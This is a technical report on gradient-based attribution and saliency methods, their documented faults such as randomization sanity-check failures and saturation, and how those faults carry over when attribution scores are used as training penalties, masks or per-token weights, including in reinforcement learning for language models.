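# Attribution scores as training weights: how the known faults of saliency methods carry over into the trained model

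## How attribution scores are computed and how they enter training

An attribution score is a number that represents how much one feature of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. A feature may be a pixel in a photograph or a token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The scores for all the features in an input form a saliency map, usually shown as a heatmap over the input. Researchers developed these scores to explain trained models. An engineer can use them to notice, for instance, that a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recounts this case.

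Some training methods now use attribution scores to penalise reliance on certain features, hide parts of the input, or make some tokens count for more than others. Tests since 2017 have shown that these scores can be wrong in specific, repeatable ways. Errors that would mislead a person looking at a heatmap change the model itself when the scores are used in training, and in many of these methods the changed model then produces the next round of scores.

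### Six ways of scoring a feature

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a linear model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. With 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the prediction is 115,000. The gradient, meaning the change in output per unit change in a feature, is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so the second ranks higher. Multiplying each gradient by the amount invested gives scores of 105,000 and 10,000, which reverses the ranking. Both rankings are valid because the gradient measures the return on an additional dollar, while the product measures how much each investment contributes to the predicted capital.

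For a neural network, $S(x)$ is the output of interest, such as the score of the class "dog", and $x_i$ is feature $i$. The *plain gradient* is $\partial S/\partial x_i$. It takes little compute because one backward pass through the network yields it for every feature. For images, the usual method is to take absolute values and keep the largest of each pixel's three colour channels. *Gradient times input* is $x_i \cdot \partial S/\partial x_i$, the product from the investment example.

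*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference input $x'$ to the real one:

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The reference, or baseline, represents the absence of information, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each token's embedding (the list of numbers a language model uses to represent the token). The scores add up exactly to $S(x) - S(x')$, a property called completeness. Computing them takes 20 to 300 evaluations of the network per input.

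*Occlusion* sets a feature to zero and measures the change in the model's output, $S(x) - S(x_{[x_i=0]})$. It requires a separate run of the model for every feature or patch, and Ancona and colleagues show that the attribution map changes with the size of the grey patch used to cover parts of the image.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) applies to convolutional networks, whose layers produce grids of activations called feature maps. It takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map $A^k$ of a late layer and averages it over the grid to get one weight $\alpha_k$ per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, giving $\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\big)$. Because a late layer has a coarse grid, the result marks regions rather than individual pixels.

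*Attention weights* need no extra computation, because a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, already produces them when it runs. They are the proportions, summing to one, in which a token mixes in information from other tokens at each layer. Some researchers read these proportions as importance, but they show only where information may flow and don't measure its effect on the output.

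Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion give the same scores on a linear model when the baseline is zero. They can disagree on even a simple nonlinear function, such as $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers. When $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while occlusion gives 1 to each, since setting either to zero reduces the output to zero. A method from game theory that averages over the orders in which features could be added gives each a half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective". More generally, Wang and colleagues point out that there are as many unknown scores as features but only one prediction to determine them.

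A disagreement between two methods therefore doesn't prove that one of them has failed. The faults that matter for training are artifacts, which are patterns in the scores that come from the method, the architecture or the input rather than from what the model relies on. Researchers call scores faithful when they reflect what the model uses and plausible when they match what a person would mark, but plausible scores can easily be unfaithful.

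"Attribution" can also refer to data attribution, which uses influence scores to estimate how much a whole training example shaped the model. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from feature attribution. The best-known data attribution methods, influence functions and TracIn, also rely on gradients, but this report does not cover them because they rank training examples, while a saliency map ranks the parts of one input.

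### Penalising the scores

The most direct way to train with attribution scores is to put them in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this with the plain gradient:

$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

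The first term is the ordinary classification loss over examples $n$ and classes $k$, which falls as the predicted probability $\hat y$ of the correct class rises. The last term keeps the parameters $\theta$ small. The middle term is new. In it, $A_{nd}$ is 1 where someone has marked feature $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The derivative measures how strongly the log probabilities, summed over classes, respond to that feature, and squaring it penalizes responses in either direction. $\lambda_1$ sets the strength of this penalty. Ross and colleagues advise raising it until the first two terms are of similar size, and used 1,000 in most experiments.

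The penalty shrinks the scores of features marked irrelevant but does not enlarge the scores of relevant ones. Ross and colleagues chose this because a model that is confident about an input should often have small gradients even on relevant features, and nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be.

To train with such an attribution penalty, the optimiser computes how each parameter affects the scores, which is a derivative of a derivative, and it can lower the loss by changing the scores directly. The mathematics predates this use. Drucker and LeCun penalised the size of input gradients in 1992 to improve generalisation, without a mask marking which gradients were undesirable.

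The best-known demonstration is Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square added in a corner. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An unpenalised network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on the test. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised test accuracy to 96%, about what the same network achieves on ordinary digits. This is a favourable case, since the experimenters knew exactly where the misleading feature was in every image.

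Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, generalised the idea. They replace the middle term by any differentiable function of the scores,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}(\theta; X, y) + \lambda\,\Omega\big(\Phi(\theta, X)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ holds the attribution scores of the whole dataset and $\Omega$, the attribution prior, expresses a belief about how they should look. Nobody has to mark individual features. One prior penalises differences between neighbouring pixels' scores, another pulls functionally related genes towards similar scores, and a third rewards maps in which a few features hold most of the total. Erion and colleagues also swapped the plain gradient for expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that draws its references at random from the training data.

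On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Erion and colleagues' smoothness prior more than doubled accuracy on images with heavy added noise but lowered accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%. They had allowed the penalty to lower accuracy by up to ten points. When they limited the drop to one point, robustness improved only modestly.

### Weighting the tokens

A training weight works differently. The score, or some function of it, multiplies one token's share of the loss:

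$$L = \sum_t \mathrm{sg}(w_t)\,\ell_t, \qquad \nabla_\theta L = \sum_t w_t\,\nabla_\theta \ell_t .$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$, and $\mathrm{sg}$ is a stop-gradient, which treats $w_t$ as a constant during differentiation. The optimiser therefore cannot lower this loss by altering the scores, which change only as a side effect of what the model learns.

The main current use is in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name. A language model answers questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and a correct answer earns a reward. No second model has to judge quality. The most common algorithm in this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model samples a group of complete responses, called rollouts, and each rollout gets an advantage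 saying how it did relative to the others:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} .$$

If two of eight rollouts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one, the correct rollouts get an advantage $\hat A_i$ of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training then uses the token loss $\ell_{i,t} = -\hat A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})$, along with safeguards that limit the size of each step. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the token it wrote. This loss makes every token in a rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

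$\hat A_i$ is the same at every position $t$, so the decisive step of a proof receives the same value as the phrase "let me think". *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) traces this to two choices. First, the reward arrives only at the end, so the total still to come is the same at every position. Second, the baseline is one average per question, whereas older methods trained a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward from each partial response. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of such methods, reports rollouts ranging from about 500 tokens for school arithmetic to over 30,000 for hard competition problems.

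*OPPO* (2026) defines the ideal credit for a token as the change in expected reward at that token, $A_t = V_{t+1} - V_t$, where $V_t$ is the chance of ending with a correct answer given the text so far. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. In one attempt, it restates the question, which leaves its chance of success at 50%, then finds the right substitution, which raises it to 90%, and finishes correctly. The ideal credit is 0 for the restatement, 0.4 for the substitution and 0.1 for the rest. A shared advantage, before division by the standard deviation, gives every token 0.5.

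Mishra and colleagues call this a failure of credit assignment, though the problem is imprecision. Over many rollouts, filler appears in good and bad answers alike and its effects on the update cancel, so in the simplified form they derive, the shared advantage moves the model in the right direction on average. Individual updates are still noisy, and the noise does more harm when responses are long. A training weight may reduce that noise, but the updates are then no longer guaranteed to be right on average, because an error that the weight repeats in every rollout does not cancel.

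Measuring $V_t$ directly takes a lot of compute because it requires sampling many continuations from many positions. Attribution offers a substitute that takes less. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) weights each token by the sensitivity of the final answer to it, with a stop-gradient to keep the update a standard policy gradient. The two measures are not equivalent, because a saliency score describes how one finished answer depends on the tokens already written, whereas $V_{t+1} - V_t$ compares the chosen token with the others the model might have written in its place. Zhang warns against treating predictive value and causal contribution as a single quantity called credit.

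Researchers disagree about whether more sensitive tokens should get larger or smaller weights. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) gives them smaller weights, the reverse of GRAIL. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) points out that plain multiplication can also change the overall size of the update from one sample to the next, so that a run with weights differs from one without them in more than how credit is distributed.

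### Using the map as a mask or a label

The map can also act on the data. A threshold $\tau$ turns the scores into a mask, and training continues on what the mask leaves:

$$\tilde x_i = m_i x_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \phi_i(x) \ge \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Saliency guided training uses attribution scores to choose which features to mask. It hides low-scoring features and penalises any change in the prediction. Thresholding the scores makes small errors matter more, because a feature scored slightly too low is removed altogether. Another approach uses the attribution map $\phi(x)$ as a target, and trains a second model $g$ (or another part of the same network) to reproduce it by minimising $\lVert g(x) - \phi(x)\rVert^2$. In both cases, training usually treats the map as given.

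Ross and colleagues tried an early version in which one model's map restricts the next model. They trained a classifier, marked every feature whose gradient was at least 67% as large as the largest one, and used those marks as the mask $A$ in the penalty for a fresh classifier:

$$A_1 = M_{0.67}\big[\nabla_x \hat y \mid \theta_0\big], \qquad \theta_1 = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta, X, y, A_1).$$

The threshold typically kept 2 to 5% of the gradient components. On Decoy MNIST, the second classifier recovered normal accuracy although nobody had pointed out the grey squares. However, the procedure does not distinguish good features from bad ones. It blocks whatever the previous model used most, and in the last rounds some classifiers relied on the squares again.

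### Four fates of an artifact

Errors in attribution scores may average out during training. Erion and colleagues rely on this when they estimate expected gradients from a single random draw per example. Each estimate is poor, but the errors vary in direction and largely cancel over thousands of updates. More data will not help if a method overrates the first words of every response, because that error does not vary.

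An artifact is *inherited* when the distortion survives training at about the size it would have had without the scores. For example, the gradient on a misleading grey square may be near zero even though the model depends on the square. A penalty on that gradient then has almost no effect, so the model continues to depend on the square.

*Amplification* means that training with the scores leaves the model or its scores more distorted than the same training without them. A feedback loop could cause this if overrated tokens receive larger updates, the model becomes more sensitive to them, and the next scores overrate them further. Testing whether this happens in practice requires a comparison run without the scores.

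The remaining possibility is that training makes the artifact true. A map may give the background of a photograph a low score although the model uses it. If training then hides the background often enough, the model stops using it and the map becomes accurate. In an Alignment Forum review of methods that use interpretability to steer training, Quintin came to favour optimising models to conform to their maps, since this can rule out many clear errors in the maps. This does make the maps more faithful, but in the photograph example the model also loses any information in the background that the task needs.

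## Randomization tests: do the scores depend on the trained model?

Replacing a neural network's parameters with random numbers erases everything it learned from its training data, so attribution scores that reflect what the model relies on should change too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and found that some widely used methods gave almost the same map for a trained network and one with random parameters.

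### Random weights and random labels

The parameter test compares maps from a trained network with maps from a network of the same architecture whose weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues ran it as a cascade, randomizing the output layer first, then the layer below it, and so on until the whole network was random. They also randomized single layers, leaving the rest as trained, to see how much the maps depended on each layer. They ran the cascade in 17 steps on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, and on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. For Inception v4 trained on X-rays, they randomized all the weights at once.

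The label test compares a method's saliency maps for two networks, one trained on correct labels and the other on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. Adebayo and colleagues trained the second network until it had memorised more than 95% of its labels, but such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If the two networks' maps match, the method cannot be showing how images relate to their correct labels.

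They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. The first two were Spearman rank correlations, one on the signed scores and one on their absolute values. This correlation is 1 when both maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the two maps, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and all four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

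The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets its negative entries to zero as it travels back through the network's ReLU units (units that output zero whenever their input is negative), which makes the maps much cleaner. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the Grad-CAM map. Both kinds of map stayed the same through the whole cascade. For one X-ray of a child's bones, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps from a network trained to estimate age and a network with random weights. The label test altered these maps, but they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

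*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) later confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the guided maps identical when early layers changed. The failure is therefore real for the later layers, but the 2018 results overstate it for the early ones, and the X-ray comparison may have the same problem.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the test result depends on whether the scores keep their signs. The rank correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers of Inception v3 were randomized. The correlation of absolute values stayed high, and the outline of a bird in one photograph remained visible after several more steps. This happens because the methods multiply by the input. A pixel with the value zero gets a score of zero whatever the gradient is, and a bright pixel tends to get a large positive or negative score. When Adebayo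 and colleagues replaced the gradient with random vectors, the structure of the image still dominated the product, especially for digits on a blank background. Taking the absolute value of such a score therefore discards most of the part that depends on the model.

### Why such maps look convincing

An edge detector is a classical image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no model or training data, yet its output closely resembles a guided backpropagation map. In a photo of a dog, the filter outlines the dog, which is what someone would hope to see if they expected a classifier to use the dog's pixels. People who judge maps by eye favor those that look plausible, and an edge filter can produce such maps without a model.

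Adebayo and colleagues traced the resemblance to the convolutional architecture. They took a network that slides one 3×3 filter $w$ over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results to get the output $S$. The gradient for an interior pixel is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km},$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform patch of sky, every pixel has the same pattern of active units around it, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At the edge of a roof the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it. This happens for any filter, including a random one. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that the same principle may hold for deeper networks, but it makes clear that an untrained network can produce a structured map.

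### Why later layers hardly affect some maps

Guided backpropagation belongs to a family of modified backpropagation methods, which send a relevance score from the output back to the input by special rules instead of the ordinary gradient. The best-known member is layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which has several variants. Sixt and colleagues tested eight of these methods. All except DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, gave maps that were largely independent of the later layers. (One LRP variant also escaped, because it is equivalent to gradient times input on common networks.)

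Several of the rules pass back only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance vector by a matrix $Z_l^+$ with no negative entries:

$$r_0 = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\, r_n .$$

Multiplying many such matrices makes the columns of the product point in nearly the same direction. A small example is the matrix with columns (2, 1) and (1, 2). The cosine similarity of its columns, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, is 0.8. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives columns (5, 4) and (4, 5), with a similarity of 0.976, and a third factor raises it to 0.997. In the limit the product has the form $c\,\gamma^{\top}$, and for any vector $v$ that arrives from the later layers

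$$c\,\gamma^{\top} v = (\gamma^{\top} v)\,c .$$

The pattern of the map is always $c$. The later layers can change only its scale or sign, and users normally rescale a map before they look at it.

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect by sending pairs of unrelated random vectors backward from the late layers of two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For nearly all the affected methods, the two results reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The last layers determine the class, so these maps hardly vary with the class. On one photograph, a common variant of LRP gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". DeepLIFT avoids the problem because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT's results converged too. They suspect the fault went unnoticed for so long partly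 because pictures in the standard datasets each contain only one class of object, so few users compared maps for two classes.

Guided backpropagation does not fit this theory, because its rule is not a chain of non-negative matrices. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, gave an account that covers both cases. A network with one hidden layer shows the idea. Its output, gradient and guided backpropagation map are

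$$S(x)=\sum_j v_j\max(0,\,w_j^{\top}x),\qquad \nabla S=\sum_{j\,\text{active}} v_j w_j,\qquad R=\sum_{j\,\text{active}} \max(0,v_j)\,w_j .$$

A unit is active only if $w_j^{\top}x$ is positive, meaning that its weight vector $w_j$ points within 90 degrees of the input $x$. In the gradient, these vectors largely cancel because $v_j$ takes both positive and negative values. Guided backpropagation keeps only the vectors with positive $v_j$, which add up to something close to $x$, so the map nearly copies the picture. Zheng and colleagues proved that $R$ approximates $x$, apart from its length, when the hidden layer is wide and its random weights favour no direction. They also showed that LRP's positive-only rule discards negative terms in a similar way.

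A second theorem extends the argument through several layers if the weight vectors are at right angles to each other and equally long. A random VGG-16 nearly meets this condition. Training does affect the maps, however. A trained VGG-16 meets the condition less well, and its maps copy the input less closely, keeping the outline of a bird but losing the leaves and branches behind it.

Deleting weights can distinguish between the two theories. If the later layers had no influence, deleting most of their weights would not change the map. But when Zheng and colleagues kept only 0.25% of the input neurons in a linear layer, and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter, the maps lost much of their content. Random weights preserve the map because they still add up to a copy of the input, which the few weights left after deletion do not.

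Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show which input information the model uses and should not be treated as importance scores. On that reading, the maps may still be useful as pictures, but a training method needs a score for each feature.

### Disputes over the verdict

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the outcome of a randomization test depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network may well respond to it as much as a trained one does. Similar maps would then be right for both networks, and we could learn nothing about the method from their similarity.

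Yona and Greenfeld built three tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In the first, they erased the bottom half of about half the digits and trained a network to spot the altered pictures. In the second, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the pictures, then trained one network to identify the added shape and another to name the digit. In the third, they paired two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. In their example maps for all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave visibly different results for trained and random networks, and on the last two it marked the object that determined the answer. The plain gradient also passed, so they suspect that the test is too weak to separate methods once the task is suitable.

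These results are consistent with the theory, because training on a new task can also change the early layers, which guided backpropagation maps depend on. A map can therefore vary with the model and still be nearly independent of the layers that determine the class.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from a conflict between two kinds of test. They blurred the highest-scoring regions of ImageNet photographs and measured how far the model's prediction fell. On this test, guided backpropagation and LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but guided backpropagation does much worse than all three under randomization.

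Part of the explanation lies in SSIM, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C_2$ is a constant. If the maps are pure noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity is very low, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the plain gradient owes some of its success to being noisy.

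Randomizing from the top also leaves much of the model unchanged. If the lower, still trained layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can respond to it either, so a faithful map gives the grass a low score both before and after randomization. Many networks, including ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized individual layers of ResNet-34, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have changed little. Strongly active units also tend to dominate the output even through random weights. Binder and colleagues prove that if two groups have the same number of activations but differ in strength by a factor of ten, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a positive sum.

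Zheng and colleagues doubt that this last effect explains the insensitivity of modified backpropagation. They compared maps computed from the strongest 10% of activations with maps computed from the weakest 10% of nonzero activations. The maps differed when they started from low layers but became the same when they started from high layers.

Binder and colleagues still accept that changing the parameters should change the map. They advise using the test as pass or fail and never to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, because a pass shows only that the scores vary with the network's parameters. A program that returned fresh random numbers for every network would pass. A failure is stronger evidence, provided that the randomized network behaves differently and a faithful map would have changed.

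*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still gives guided backpropagation as the example of a method that fails sanity checks.

Guided backpropagation still does well on other measures. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, compared methods on VGG-16 and found that its highest-scoring pixel lay inside the labelled object in 88% of images, compared with 80% for integrated gradients and 46% for random scores. This measures plausibility, and an edge filter might do well on it too. But guided backpropagation also beat integrated gradients when they deleted the top-scoring pixels and measured the drop in the class score. Zheng and colleagues argue that this happens because the high-scoring pixels activate many units, so removing them disrupts the network. Such a score can find pixels with a large effect without showing which class they support.

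### Conspicuous pixels

A method's scores may depend only slightly on the model and mostly on the picture. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, measured the two influences separately. They trained networks to tell 4,800 cats from 4,800 dogs under three conditions. In the confounded condition, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful clue. In the balanced condition, it appeared on half of each, and in the third it never appeared during training.

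The confounded networks learned to use the watermark. On test images with the same imbalance, they ranked a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time. When the watermark was equally common on both animals, this fell to 79%. A faithful score should therefore give the watermark far more importance in these networks than in the balanced ones.

Whether the network had learned the watermark as a clue or as an irrelevant mark hardly affected the scores, explaining at most 3% of the variation in importance. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67%, depending on the method. With each of the five methods tested, including integrated gradients and two variants of LRP, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance in all three conditions. Without a watermark, the same area received about the average.

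Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had the high values. This left the pictures and the networks' accuracy essentially unchanged, but two methods that multiply by the input now assigned less importance to the watermark than to the same area without it. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal in two of the three conditions. Deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation) and one variant of LRP still marked the watermark, as an edge filter does.

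Clark and colleagues tested only one type of network, and they tested neither the plain gradient nor Grad-CAM. They also took absolute values, which hides the part of an input-multiplied score that is most sensitive to the model. A network may use even an uninformative watermark, for example to subtract it from the animal underneath, so some of the importance assigned to the watermark could be faithful. But none of this explains why a network that depends on the watermark gets almost the same scores as one for which the watermark is uninformative.

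### Words instead of pixels

Most of the newer training methods weight text, and the results for images do not carry over directly to text. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the parameter test on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. On images, the integrated gradients maps kept the structure of the picture after randomization, and leaving out the multiplication by the input cut the SSIM similarity score almost in half. On text, the similarity fell to around zero with or without the multiplication.

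The difference comes from how a word gets its score. A token's embedding has no visual layout, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues added up the signed scores of all the numbers in it. After randomization, the positive and negative scores tend to cancel. They could not cancel if the method added up absolute values.

Newer evidence on text is mixed. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, studied a language model that predicts a user's film ratings from a written profile of their tastes. They used gradients to score the words in the profiles, then repeated the scoring with random weights. Eleven of the 20 highest-scoring words were the same both times.

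The rank correlation between the trained and random models' scores over all the words compared was only 0.229, so the overlap between their top-20 lists is not a clear failure. Chance may also explain much of the overlap. The p-value of 0.027 that Mamie and van den Bergh report for another correlation in this analysis corresponds to about 48 words. If both top-20 lists came from a set of that size, they would share about eight words by chance. Training also changed how genre words such as "romance" or "crime" scored. They received about half the score of other words in the trained model and slightly more than other words in the random one.

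The correlation was much higher, at 0.807, when Mamie and van den Bergh kept the trained model and shuffled the words in each profile. This tests sensitivity to word order and gives little evidence about whether the scores depend on training. If the model makes little use of word order, faithful scores would also change little after shuffling. The low scores for genre words may be accurate too, since editing the genres in a profile did not make the model favour films in those genres. More worryingly, rarer words tended to score higher (a correlation of −0.32 with word frequency), which could give unusual words extra weight whatever their role.

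### The consequence for training weights

Suppose a method fails the parameter test outright. Its scores for a trained network with parameters $\theta$ and for a random one with parameters $\theta_0$ are then nearly the same, and so are the training weights computed from them:

$$w_t(x;\theta)\approx w_t(x;\theta_0), \qquad \nabla_\theta L=\sum_t w_t\,\nabla_\theta \ell_t \approx \sum_t w_t(x;\theta_0)\,\nabla_\theta \ell_t .$$

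Because the weights depend only on the input, training in effect follows a fixed rule, such as "count edges more", that someone could have written down before training began. The rule may help if edges matter for the task, but it does not adjust as the model learns, and an improvement would not be evidence that the scores had found what the model relies on. Gradient times input can also produce weights that depend only on the input once the code takes absolute values, so a test of a training pipeline has to use the final weights. When a map hardly varies with the class, the weights are almost the same whether the score explains the right answer or a wrong one.

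## Saturation and input shifts: scores that vanish or change while the model's behaviour does not

Randomization tests check that scores change when the model changes. Scores should also stay the same when the data and the model change in a way that leaves every prediction the same, and a feature that determined the output should not get a score of zero. Several common methods violate these requirements on functions simple enough to work through by hand.

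### Features that determine the output and score zero

Suppose a medical classifier looks for two signs of a disease and outputs $f(x_1,x_2)=\min(1,\;x_1+x_2)$, so it is certain once it finds either sign. When both are present, $x_1=x_2=1$ and the sum is 2. A small change in either feature leaves the sum above 1 and the output at 1, a state researchers call saturation. Both gradients are therefore zero, and so is gradient times input.

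Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that occlusion fails here too. Removing the first feature gives $f(0,1)=1$ and removing the second gives $f(1,0)=1$, so neither removal changes the output, which drops to 0 only when both features are removed.

The zero scores are correct in a narrow sense, since the model needs neither sign while the other is present. But a third feature that the model ignores would also score zero, and a training method that uses only the scores cannot distinguish it from the two signs that produced the diagnosis. Something similar may happen in text when a solution states a key result twice and deleting either statement changes little.

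Integrated gradients recovers the missing credit by starting from a reference input, here $(0,0)$. Along the straight path both features equal $\alpha$ and the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The gradient for each feature is 1 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second:

$$\phi_1=\phi_2=(1-0)\left(\int_0^{1/2}1\,d\alpha+\int_{1/2}^{1}0\,d\alpha\right)=\tfrac12 .$$

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT method gets the same result in one backward pass. A network can compute this function as $f=1-h$, with $h=\max(0,\,1-x_1-x_2)$. Between the reference and the input, the quantity inside the ReLU falls by 2, from 1 to −1, while the ReLU's output $h$ falls by 1. DeepLIFT replaces the ReLU's slope, which is zero at the input, with the ratio of these two changes, ½. Each feature changed by 1, so it receives a score of ½.

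Scores can also jump when the output hardly changes. For a single ReLU unit, $y=\max(0,\,x-10)$, moving $x$ from 9.99 to 10.01 raises the output from 0 to only 0.01 but raises gradient times input from 0 to 10.01. DeepLIFT with a reference of zero gives 0.01 at $x=10.01$. Shrikumar and colleagues saw this effect in networks they trained to find short patterns in simulated DNA. Gradient times input rose suddenly once a stretch of DNA matched a pattern moderately well and then hardly distinguished moderate matches from strong ones, so it could overrate weak matches.

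DeepLIFT has a weakness of its own, because its scores depend on how a network computes its function. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks that give the same output for every input:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

At $x_1=3$, $x_2=1$ with a reference of zero, DeepLIFT's ratio rule gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both because it uses only the gradients of the function as a whole.

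Saturation matters more often in some models than in others. Shrikumar and colleagues tested several methods on handwritten digits, using each to choose which pixels to erase so that one digit would turn into another. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that saturation is rare in that setting.

### The flat part of the path

Erion and colleagues argue that integrated gradients avoids saturation because its scores add up to the change in output. However, this property fixes only the total, so a change of 1 could be split between two features as 0.5 and 0.5 or as 50 and −49.

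Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much the flat part of the path contributes. For 2,500 ImageNet photographs, they tracked the logit of the correct class, which is its score before the network converts scores into probabilities. They split each path where the logit had completed 90% of its rise. In Inception-v3, this point was on average 28% of the way along the path.

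The scores from the flat part of the path can add up to only 10% of the total, but their overall size (the square root of the sum of squares) was about 2.5 times that of the scores from the steep part. In ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the ratios were 1.8 and 1.7. Large positive and negative scores cancelled in the sum but still dominated the map. For Inception-v3, the full map had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the map from the flat part and 0.63 with the map from the steep part.

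Miglani and colleagues deleted pixels in order of their scores and found that, on all three networks, scores from the steep part of the path alone gave a better ranking than scores from the full path. The test may have favoured the steep part somewhat, because it set deleted pixels to zero, the same value as the reference where the path starts. Scores from the flat part were also more sensitive to small amounts of noise in the image, so integrated gradients reduces the saturation problem without removing it.

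### What a reference costs

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both require someone to choose a reference. In the disease example, the reference $(0,0)$ gave each sign a score of $\tfrac12$. If the reference is $(0.5,\,0)$, integrated gradients gives the two signs $\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac13$. If it is $(0,1)$, both signs score zero, because the output is already 1 at the start of the path.

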